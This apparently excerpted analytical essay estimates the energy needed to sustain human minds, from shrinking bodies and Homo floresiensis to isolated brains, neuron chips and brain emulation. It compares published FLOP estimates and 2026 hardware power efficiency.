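A few people have seriously proposed making people smaller to help the climate. The best-known proposal is *Human Engineering and Climate Change* (2012), by Matthew Liao, Rebecca Roache and Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation. The paper suggests that parents might choose to have shorter children, for instance by selecting embryos.

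Cutting average American height by 15 centimetres would reduce men's weight by 23%, women's weight by 25%, and metabolic rates by 15 to 18%, according to figures reported in Nautilus. That would save 12 to 15 watts per person. Kleiber's law gives a similar drop in metabolic rate, 18 to 19%, for the same loss of mass.

The mass figures are based on weight falling with the cube of height. Among real adults, the relationship is closer to the square, which is why the body mass index divides weight by height squared. With the square, the saving would be only about 12 to 14%.

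Smaller people would need less of other things besides food. An article on the proposal in the Bendigo Advertiser points out that heavier passengers make cars burn more fuel, and that larger people need more fabric and wear out shoes and furniture faster. These savings could matter more than food if an AI meant to provide a decent material life, which takes about 485 watts, because much of that energy goes to homes and travel. A person 80 centimetres tall could have an equally roomy flat with less than a quarter of the floor area. Nobody seems to have worked out a full energy budget for such a life, so the five-fold limit applies only to feeding people.

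The Dutch artist Arne Hendriks has campaigned for people to shrink to 50 centimetres. Liao objected in Nautilus that people that small would be eaten by cats. An adult brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, would also be too large for a 50-centimetre person, who would weigh about 1.8 kilograms with ordinary proportions. If the brain shrank in proportion, it would have around 2 billion neurons, slightly more than an owl monkey's.

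Real people that short have different proportions. Chandra Bahadur Dangi of Nepal, the shortest adult on record, was 54.6 centimetres tall, weighed 14.5 kilograms and lived to 75. Kleiber's law gives 25 watts for that weight, though he probably used more because of his brain. He is the best evidence that an adult can live a human life on about a third of the usual power.

In *On the limited appeal of human engineering* (2014), Zwarthoed objected that every method of reducing height, from advanced technology to undernourishment, seems to have very undesirable consequences. This is a good reason for parents not to try them. An AI would have the same reason only if its preference included how well people live as well as whether they exist.

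### The small-brained people of Flores

In 2003, archaeologists digging in Liang Bua, a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, found the skeleton of an adult about 106 centimetres tall. Peter Brown, Michael Morwood and colleagues assigned it to a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, the following year. Later measurements put its brain at about 426 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the modern human average. The bones from the cave are about 60,000 to 100,000 years old, and the stone tools that researchers attribute to the species are roughly 50,000 to 190,000 years old.

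If its neurons were as densely packed as ours, the *Homo floresiensis* brain had about 25 billion of them and used about 7 watts. Body mass estimates vary widely, but at 30 kilograms Kleiber's law gives 44 watts for the whole body, so *H. floresiensis* probably used about half as much energy as we do.

The tools and bones are decent evidence of practical ability. These people struck sharp flakes from stones, and cut marks on bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, suggest they butchered large animals. Their population survived for a very long time on an island with Komodo dragons. Few researchers still think the skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, as some argued early on, partly because excavators have since found even smaller fossils on Flores that are about 700,000 years old.

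No one knows whether *Homo floresiensis* could talk, and its bones and stone flakes are unlikely to settle the question. Casts of the inside of the skull show the shape of the brain's surface but not its wiring. The tools are a poor guide too, because people with full-sized brains have also made simple flakes when they needed nothing more. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether a 7-watt brain can support a human mind.

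The table compares these cases at rest.

| Case | Body mass (kg) | Resting power (watts) | Saving compared with an ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 70 | 82 | None |
| Adult 15 centimetres shorter | About 53 | 67 to 70 | 1.2-fold |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 30 | About 44 | 1.9-fold |
| Tiny adult with a full-sized brain | 7 | About 29 | 2.8-fold |
| Human brain with perfectly efficient life support | None | 16 to 20 | 4- to 5-fold |
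| Tiny adult with a brain in proportion | 7 | About 15 | 5.6-fold |

An AI running a sealed shelter could save more energy by replacing lamp-grown crops with synthetic food than by shrinking the people, though it could do both. If its concept of a human were loose enough to include the last row of the table, it might well also include creatures that need even less energy.

### Brains on machines

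Removing the body entirely is harder than shrinking it. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale attached the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours to a system called BrainEx. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* describes how a pump, a filter and gas mixers circulated a blood substitute through each brain at body temperature for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the apparatus to a heart-lung machine combined with a dialysis machine.

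Fewer cells died than in untreated brains, blood vessels responded again, and the tissue resumed metabolism. Some neurons still worked when the researchers tested them in slices. But there was no electrical activity across the brain as a whole, and according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, its absence rules out any recovery of consciousness. The fluid contained a drug that reduces neural activity, so the experiment did not test whether brain-wide activity could return.

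In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) used a machine to control the blood supply to the living brains of anaesthetised pigs. The brains stayed in the pigs' heads, and their activity changed little over several hours. This shows that a machine can pump blood to the brain in place of the heart, though the pigs still supplied the other organs.

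*Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* compared isolated brains kept on a circuit of blood-based fluid with others whose circuit also included a liver. The brains with a liver did better. But the liver is one of the few organs that use as much energy as the brain, so keeping one for every brain would cancel much of the energy saved by removing the body.

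Pumping three quarters of a litre of blood a minute through the brain at normal blood pressure takes only about 0.2 watts. Oxygenating, cleaning and warming the blood with today's equipment takes far more, and a hospital dialysis machine alone can draw around a kilowatt. A human body does all of this, moves around and repairs itself for decades on about 64 watts. With current technology, an isolated brain would need more power than a whole person, and even perfect technology would only reach the same five-fold limit.

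### Neurons on chips

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells a device called the CL1, which keeps human neurons alive on a silicon chip and exchanges electrical signals with them. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, measured the power draw of 67 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, including life support. (A widely repeated figure of 850 to 1,000 watts per unit is really for a full rack, according to a correction in The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons*.)

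So a CL1 draws about as much power as a human brain. The brain has 86 billion neurons, whereas Zhou and colleagues put at most 200,000 on each chip. That works out as follows:

- CL1: 22.7 watts ÷ 200,000 neurons ≈ 1.1 × 10^-4 watts per neuron
- Living person, counting the whole body as life support: 82 watts ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ 9.5 × 10^-10 watts per neuron

The CL1 needs about 120,000 times as much power per neuron. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives a higher count of 800,000 neurons per unit, which would reduce the ratio to 30,000. At the lower count, matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 430,000 units, which would draw about 10 megawatts and cost $15 billion at the $35,000 per unit that TechRadar reports. Cortical Labs says the neurons live for up to six months.

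These ratios are a poor guide to what neuron chips could eventually achieve. The neurons probably use less than a thousandth of a watt, and nearly all the rest of the power goes to pumps, heating, gas mixing and electronics, which could serve many more cells. Current plans are still small. Tom's Hardware reports that a data centre in Singapore may eventually hold up to 1,000 units. Together they would have as many neurons as one rat and draw about 23 kilowatts, while a rat's brain uses 0.06 watts.

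Having the same number of neurons as a brain does not make a culture equivalent to that brain. Zhou and colleagues trained their cultures to steer towards simulated food on a six-by-six grid. With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39% to 53% over five rounds, where chance would give 33%. The cultures learned in fewer rounds than a small artificial neural network, but their abilities are still very far from a person's.

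### Small robot bodies

An emulation could also have a small body, made of metal and plastic. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy full of emulations, or "ems", and argues that the right body size for an em depends on how fast its mind runs. A body about a millimetre tall would suit an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

This is because limbs made of similar materials can move at roughly the same top speed whatever their size, so a limb a thousandth as long finishes its swing in a thousandth of the time. To a fast em in a human-sized body, raising an arm would seem to take many minutes. Animals show a weaker version of this pattern. An elephant's fastest reflex takes about 17 times as long as a shrew's.

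With existing hardware, a computer that could run a human mind would not fit in a millimetre-tall robot, so the em would have to control the robot remotely. Signal delay would then limit how far away the em could be. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit for two such ems to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

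A robot body a thousandth as tall would need about a millionth of the power to move. At a constant limb speed, the energy in each swing falls with the cube of body length, while the number of swings per second rises as the length falls, so power falls with the square of length. But the mind would have to run about a thousand times faster to control the faster limbs. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, so the mind would need about a thousand times more power. Slowing the mind down would save computing, but a slower em suits a larger body, which takes more power to move.

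An AI could avoid this trade-off and keep an emulation's power use low by giving it a simulated body. Hanson expects most emulations to live and work this way.

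## How many operations per second a brain emulation needs

Published estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human brain at normal speed range from around 10^13 FLOP/s, which a single graphics chip can manage, to 10^43 FLOP/s. Most of the spread comes from how much of each cell's biology the emulation includes and how often it recalculates the connections between cells.

### How the count works

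A neuron adds up electrical signals from other neurons, and when the total is high enough it sends an impulse along its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions where an impulse in one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of the next. A computer model stores a few numbers for every neuron and synapse and keeps updating them, so the count is:

operations per second = (neurons × operations per update × updates per second) + (synapses × operations per update × updates per second)

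The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, according to the website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each neuron takes 5 operations to update, each synapse takes 10, and the computer updates them all 1,000 times a second. The neurons then need 1.5 million operations per second and the synapses need 62 million.

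Synapses dominate the operation count even more in humans, who have thousands per neuron, than in the worm, which has about twenty. The number of human neurons, 86 billion, is fairly certain, but the number of synapses is not. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, uses 170 trillion, while Sandberg and Bostrom used 10^15 in 2008. Estimates based on the same model can therefore differ by a factor of about six.

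### Models of a single neuron

The simplest model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which works like a leaking bucket. Incoming impulses pour charge in, and the charge drains away. If the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the bucket empties. At each step the computer calculates:

new voltage = old voltage + (step length ÷ time constant) × (resting voltage − old voltage + input)

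The time constant sets how fast the simulated neuron's voltage leaks away. If the division by this constant is done in advance, each step takes four operations to update the voltage and one to compare it with the threshold. At one step per millisecond, each neuron needs five operations per simulated millisecond.

Real neurons do things a leaky bucket can't, such as firing in bursts. In 2003 the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich published a model that adds a second variable, u, for the cell's recovery after firing:

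v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage, I the input, v′ and u′ the rates of change, and a and b are settings that differ between types of neuron. When v reaches a peak, the model resets both variables. According to Izhikevich's comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the model takes 13 operations per millisecond and captures 21 biological features of firing, compared with 3 for integrate-and-fire. The operation count is low partly because the time steps are coarse. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model's behaviour can change with the step length, and that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

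Unlike those two models, the Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the physical processes in the cell. It calculates the currents of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane and the opening and closing of the channels that carry them. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it in 1952 from experiments on a squid's nerve fibre. The model takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond and reproduces 19 of the features on Izhikevich's list.

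Simpler models treat the neuron as a single point, but real neurons have long branches (dendrites) that receive most of their input, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can be very different from the voltage at the cell body. Many-compartment models divide the cell into short sections, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and let current flow between neighbouring sections. Modellers usually make the sections short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% from one to the next. A heavily branched cell therefore needs sections of 10 micrometres or less, and perhaps as many sections as it has synapses.

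The most detailed models simulate individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues report that atom-level simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They don't expect anyone to simulate a whole neuron this way, let alone a brain, but think such simulations could supply numbers for simpler models.

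| Neuron model | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 5 |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable | 13, or far more with fine steps |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | A voltage and the state of the ion channels | About 1,200 |
| Five compartments | Five linked Hodgkin-Huxley sections | About 3,500 |
| Many compartments | Hundreds to ten thousand sections | 10^5 to 10^7 |
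| Molecular | Every molecule in the cell | About 10^29, from Sandberg and Bostrom's whole-brain figure |

Synapse models also range from simple to detailed. The simplest treat a synapse as a fixed number that the computer adds to the receiving neuron's input whenever an impulse arrives. More realistic ones produce a current that rises and fades over several milliseconds. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each synapse also has a stock of resources that impulses use up and that recovers over time, so heavy use temporarily weakens the synapse. Other models let synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly depending on which of the two connected neurons fired first, which is how many neuroscientists think the brain stores memories.

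### The same simple brain, counted twice

Take 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 170 trillion simple synapses at 10 operations per update. A time-stepped simulation updates every one of them at every tick of a clock. With 1,000 ticks a second:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 5 × 1,000 ≈ 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10 × 1,000 = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Almost all of that work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so at nearly every tick a synapse has nothing to pass on. An event-driven simulation leaves each synapse alone until an impulse reaches it. If that happens once a second, and the computer still steps the neurons as before:

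- neurons: 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10 × 1 = 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The total falls from 1.7 × 10^18 to about 2 × 10^15, a factor of 800, with the same neurons and wiring. The best-known estimates for the human brain are 10^18 and 10^15 FLOP/s. Much of the gap between them therefore comes from differences in programming and is little evidence of how complicated brains are.

A computer can skip the idle ticks because a synapse's fatigue wears off along a known curve between impulses. When the next impulse arrives, the computer can calculate all the recovery since the last one in a single step, much as a bank can wait until the next deposit to add the interest a savings account has earned since the last one.

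According to the 2026 essay, a Tsodyks-Markram synapse needs about 8 operations per tick, or about 100 for the catch-up at each impulse. At 10,000 ticks a second, a common choice for detailed models, updating every tick takes 80,000 operations a second, while catching up takes 100 if neurons fire once a second on average. At three times a second, the saving drops from 800-fold to about 270-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in large, dense, very active networks, keeping track of all the impulses could cancel the benefit.

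Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that the two methods were about equally fast, but their formula for the time-stepped method already includes the big saving, because it steps only the neurons and treats synapses as events. They assumed that each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, and that the clock ticks 10,000 times a second. Each neuron therefore gets 10,000 scheduled updates a second under the time-stepped method and 10,000 incoming impulses under the event-driven one.

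### From spiking networks down to chemistry

A table in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists the computing demands of a human emulation at each level of detail. These estimates include updating the synapses at each time step.

| Level | What the computer updates | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections among 10^8 groups | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 1,000 | 10^18 |
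| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 100 small chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10 states for each protein | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | 100 states or locations for each | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

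People who cite the roadmap usually give its range as 10^15 to 10^30, leaving off the last row. Two of the table's entries also don't match their own inputs. For the spiking network, 10^15 synapses at 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second comes to 10^19, not the printed 10^18. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10^21, not the printed 10^22. These tenfold errors hardly matter in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, but they carry over into any power estimate based on either figure.

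Better programming would also make the spiking-network entry much smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom's own formula for the compute required gives between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s with the inputs from their table. In the table, they get down to 10^15 only by grouping neurons about a thousand at a time.

The estimates for the chemical levels of emulation may be too high for a similar reason. The metabolome figure is based on recalculating every chemical in every compartment 10,000 times a second. Some chemicals, such as calcium, change that fast, but many change over seconds or minutes. Updating all 10^18 quantities once a second, at the same 1,000 operations each, would take 10^21 FLOP/s, less than the table's figure for electrophysiology.

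### Matching a brain's abilities

The most quoted estimate, 10^15 operations per second, comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the figure.

The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's workings closely enough to do the same tasks. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. An event-driven count would give the same range by multiplying the 10^13 to 10^15 impulses that cross synapses each second by 1 to 100 operations per impulse.

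The functional method takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina in the 1990s and estimated about 10^14 instructions per second for a whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than the equivalent of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this sort of bound, but doesn't consider the argument airtight.

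The communication method, which Carlsmith mentions only briefly, compares the amount of signalling in brains and computers. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that signals cross links in the brain's network between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times a second. That implies roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s if brains do as much arithmetic per signal as supercomputers, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

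Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and warns that the choice of experts may have biased the results towards low numbers.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing it takes to do what people can do, and his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is often mistakenly used as the requirement for an emulation. A computer that matched human abilities at that speed need not resemble any particular person. Copying one person could take much more detail, so the figure is better evidence about imitations than about uploads. It would apply to uploads only if the features that make people capable were also enough to preserve who they are.

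### A middling amount of detail

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues instead start with a list of cells and equations, and work out two scenarios. The simple one uses integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose current rises and fades. The moderately complex one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses, on the view that a few compartments often capture the main effects of dendrites.

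The 2026 essay quotes the report's data repository for the moderately complex case. Each neuron needs 3.45 million FLOP/s and each synapse 80,000, with a clock of 10,000 ticks a second:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The report's website rounds the total to about 10^19 FLOP/s and puts a mouse at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. Elsewhere, the report gives only 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, apparently because that figure counts only the neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an article for general readers by Schons, one of the report's co-authors, puts a simple model neuron at one to ten million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that gives about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a human. This estimate, too, probably leaves out most of the computation in the synapses.

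Event-driven synapses help less here than in the simple brain. They cut synaptic compute to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but the neurons still need 3 × 10^17 because Hodgkin-Huxley voltages change continuously, so the computer can't easily skip updates. Neurons then account for nearly all the compute, which makes the choice of neuron model matter much more than it did before synapses were event-driven.

| | Computer updates every synapse at every tick | Computer updates synapses only when impulses arrive |
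|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, simple synapses, 1,000 ticks a second | 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Five-compartment neurons, synapses that tire, 10,000 ticks a second | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither scenario is an upper bound. Both leave out lasting changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories. They also leave out glia (non-neuronal brain cells, some of which influence signalling) and neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread through the tissue and change how groups of neurons respond.

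These omissions are serious if the emulation is meant to be a person, but they may not add much computation. The 2026 essay estimates that simulating lasting changes in synapses would roughly double the total, or multiply it by five in a bad case. An AI model wrote most of the essay's appendix on computing. Most of the mechanisms work over minutes or hours, so the computer can update them rarely. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, so giving each glial cell a five-compartment model would add another 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

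Simulating neuromodulators could also take little compute. Dividing a brain into cubes 10 micrometres across gives about 1.4 × 10^12 cubes. (This number follows from Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, although they print 1.4 × 10^18.) Tracking 100 chemicals in every cube, with ten operations per chemical per update and 100 updates a second, would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The essay estimates 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for an emulation that includes lasting changes in the synapses and uses event-driven updates. The calculation wrongly halves the number of operations because the computer could use less precise numbers, which would make each operation faster but wouldn't reduce how many are needed. Correcting this gives 6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With either range, about 10^18 FLOP/s is a sensible central figure for an emulation with moderately detailed neurons that can learn. This happens to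 match Sandberg and Bostrom's number for a much cruder model.

Real simulations have needed much more computing power than such counts suggest. In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer. The machine had a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. About 6 million operations were therefore available per synapse for each simulated second, compared with 80,000 in the 2025 figures. Much of the difference probably comes from time the processors spent waiting for data.

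### How much detail is enough

Nobody knows which level of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's table a faithful emulation needs. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap tended to think it would need detailed electrophysiology, but Carlsmith's later review of the evidence suggests that a simpler model would be enough, at least for matching the brain's abilities.

One argument for simple neuron models is that they have already reproduced some of a real brain's activity. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly's brain that used simple neurons and the real wiring of all 140,000 of them. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also captured a grooming response. But as Schons points out, most of the virtual brain was inactive,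 and the model could not fly, court or learn.

Human-scale simulations are weaker evidence. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and compared the results with brain scans of a person looking at pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues report correlations of 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. But each point in such a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so a model could match the scan even if it simulated every individual neuron incorrectly. The researchers also guessed the wiring from scans far too coarse to show single cells.

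Brains are noisy and tolerate damage, which is another reason to expect simple models to suffice. Two identical brains would soon differ because of random events in their cells, so an emulation doesn't need to reproduce effects smaller than that noise. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and talk, and a mind that depended on the exact state of every protein would presumably be more fragile than that.

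Other evidence, however, suggests that single neurons are complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. When the researchers removed a type of receptor that lets dendrites amplify clusters of input, a single hidden layer was enough. So the dendrites of one cell may do a fair amount of computing by themselves. But the neuron in the study was itself simulated, and a living brain may not use all the complexity its cells are capable of.

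The compute needed depends on how finely a modeller divides each neuron's branches into compartments. At the 2025 report's rate of about 690,000 FLOP/s per compartment, the brain would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s with five compartments per neuron and 3 × 10^19 with five hundred. One compartment for every synapse would take 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, depending on the number of synapses.

The strongest evidence that an emulation needs chemical detail concerns changes over days and years. According to the 2026 essay, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, antidepressants alter emotional responses, and a one-amino-acid difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the right person and then gradually change, much as someone does on a long course of medication.

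Although this shows that chemistry matters, the emulation may not have to calculate the chemistry while it runs. A modeller could represent a drug that strengthens inhibition by strengthening the inhibitory synapses. More generally, researchers could use experiments or molecular simulations to find out how synapses change, then put a short formula summarising the results in the emulation. Finding the formula by simulation might take a lot of computing. According to the essay, simulating about a thousand signalling molecules in a single dendritic spine (the tiny bump on which a synapse sits) for ten seconds took some 2,400 hours of processor time. But researchers would do this work before the emulation ran, so it would add nothing to the computing needed to run a person for a thousand years.

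The dispute over how much compute an emulation needs is therefore about whether short formulas can describe the slow chemistry of a synapse. If they can, 10^18 FLOP/s may be enough for a faithful copy. If each synapse's future depends on hundreds of chemicals whose interactions nobody can summarise, the requirement could be 10^21 FLOP/s or more, even with sparing updates. The lower figure is more likely because biology has many examples of complicated machinery with simple overall behaviour, but nobody has shown that learning in a whole brain can be simplified this way.

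### What small animals could settle

Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for almost forty years and still can't emulate it. Critics of brain emulation often bring this up, and it might suggest that wiring and simple neurons are not enough. Schons attributes the failure to missing data instead. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that can't move. The wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong each connection is, so modellers have to guess, and a model with bad guesses will fail at any level of detail.

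To separate the two explanations, researchers would need full data from one animal and several models built from it. A larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, would suit the purpose, and so would a fruit fly. The experiment could go like this:

1. Record as many neurons as possible while the animal behaves and learns something, and use light to switch chosen neurons on and off.
2. Preserve the same animal's brain, then map its wiring and label the main types of receptor.
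3. Build a series of models from these data, starting with integrate-and-fire neurons and adding compartments, neuromodulators and chemistry.
4. Fit each model to part of the recordings, and test it on the rest, on the effects of switching off neurons it has no data about, and on whether it learns what the animal learned.
5. Find the point at which further detail stops improving the predictions, allowing for how much a real animal varies from one trial to the next.

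The ZAPBench benchmark scores models on how well they predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from the previous 10 seconds. It uses one measurement a second, which is too slow to detect individual impulses, so it can't yet measure how well a model predicts impulse timing.

Computing power would not be the obstacle to emulating a fly brain. At the 2025 report's rates, a model with 140,000 five-compartment neurons and 50 million synapses needs about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Researchers could make the model a thousand times more detailed and still run it on a modest cluster, especially if they let it run slowly.

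A failed fly model would be stronger evidence about human brains than a successful one. If a fly model without detailed chemistry failed despite good data, a human emulation would very likely need the chemistry too, and estimates around 10^15 operations per second would look far too low for copying a person. Success with integrate-and-fire neurons would leave the human case partly open, because neurons in the human cortex have far larger and more elaborate dendrites than a fly's. A mouse would be a better test of dendrites, but its brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

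## What an emulation would draw on today's hardware

The central estimate for an emulation with moderately detailed neurons is 10^18 operations per second. On the computers of 2026, that would draw between 2 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. The range is wide mostly because brain simulations use little of their hardware's capacity. The largest ones perform about 1 or 2% of the arithmetic their machines are capable of.

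### From operations to watts

Dividing operations per second by operations per joule gives the power of a computer that is always busy and needs no cooling. A realistic formula has two more terms:

power = (operations per second × overhead) ÷ (operations per joule × share of peak speed)

Overhead is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. It is about 1.1 in the best data centres and about 1.5 in ordinary ones, with most of the extra going to cooling. The share of peak speed is the fraction of a chip's advertised arithmetic speed that a program achieves.

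Suppose an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, the hardware can perform 10^12 operations per joule at its peak, the overhead factor is 1.2 and the program reaches 10% of peak. The hardware then performs 10^11 operations per joule, and the emulation draws 1.2 × 10^18 ÷ 10^11 watts, or 12 megawatts. The simple formula, which leaves out overhead and assumes peak performance, would give 1 megawatt.

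### How efficient computers are in 2026

A figure for hardware efficiency means little without the precision of the numbers used, because numbers stored in fewer bits need smaller circuits and less energy to multiply. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number about three.

The standard ranking of supercomputers times each machine as it solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) ranks the French machine KAIROS as the most efficient, at 73.28 billion (7.3 × 10^10) operations per joule. Bigger machines are slightly less efficient. JUPITER, a German machine several hundred times as fast as KAIROS, performs 63 billion operations per joule, according to Security Informed (2025).

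Supercomputers can perform many more operations per second at lower precision. On a benchmark that mixes precisions, the American machine El Capitan reached 16.7 × 10^18 operations per second, 9.2 times its 64-bit score according to IT-Online. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, so it performed about 5.6 × 10^11 operations per joule. SoftBank's CHIE-4 scored 24.4 times higher with mixed precision than with 64-bit.

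AI chips are more efficient. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. The newer B200 performs about 2.2 × 10^12 per joule. But a server with eight B200s also has to power its processors, memory and fans, so at its maximum of 14.3 kilowatts it performs about 1.3 × 10^12 per joule. The round figure of 10^12 is therefore about right for a good AI server at full load, including cooling. Chips can perform several times as many operations per joule with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but these are too imprecise for most brain models.

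Even 16 bits may be too few. A simulated voltage changes only slightly at each step, and in 16-bit arithmetic any change smaller than about one part in 4,000 is lost to rounding. At 10,000 steps a second, many slow changes are smaller than that. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic in their estimates of computing needs, while many brain simulators use 32 or 64 bits.

The AI chips' ratings apply only to multiplying large grids of numbers, which is done by special circuits. Updating a neuron's voltage is mostly a different kind of work and relies on the general-purpose circuits. On those, the H100 does 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about 10^11 per joule, which is a fifteenth of its 16-bit rating and not much better than KAIROS.

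### The power for four sizes of emulation

The share of peak speed that a simulation reaches matters more than any of this. The best evidence comes from *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a run with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It used 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a Chinese machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026. Together, the nodes have a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second (120.6 trillion each). The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or 1.1% of that.

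Each node holds two processors, which *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) lists at 690 watts each. If they drew that much throughout, the processors alone used 25 megawatts, and the simulation performed about 10^9 operations per joule, a thousandth of the round figure.

The table applies these efficiencies to four operation counts from Carlsmith and from Sandberg and Bostrom. Every column of power figures except the first includes an overhead factor of 1.2.

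| Operations per second | What they might run | Round 10^12 per joule | AI server, 16-bit, 40% of peak | KAIROS, 64-bit | As efficient as CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | A program with a brain's abilities, or a very crude emulation | 1 kW | 2.4 kW | 16 kW | 1.2 MW |
| 10^18 | An emulation with moderately detailed neurons | 1 MW | 2.4 MW | 16 MW | 1.2 GW |
| 10^22 | Detailed electrophysiology | 10 GW | 24 GW | 160 GW | 12 TW |
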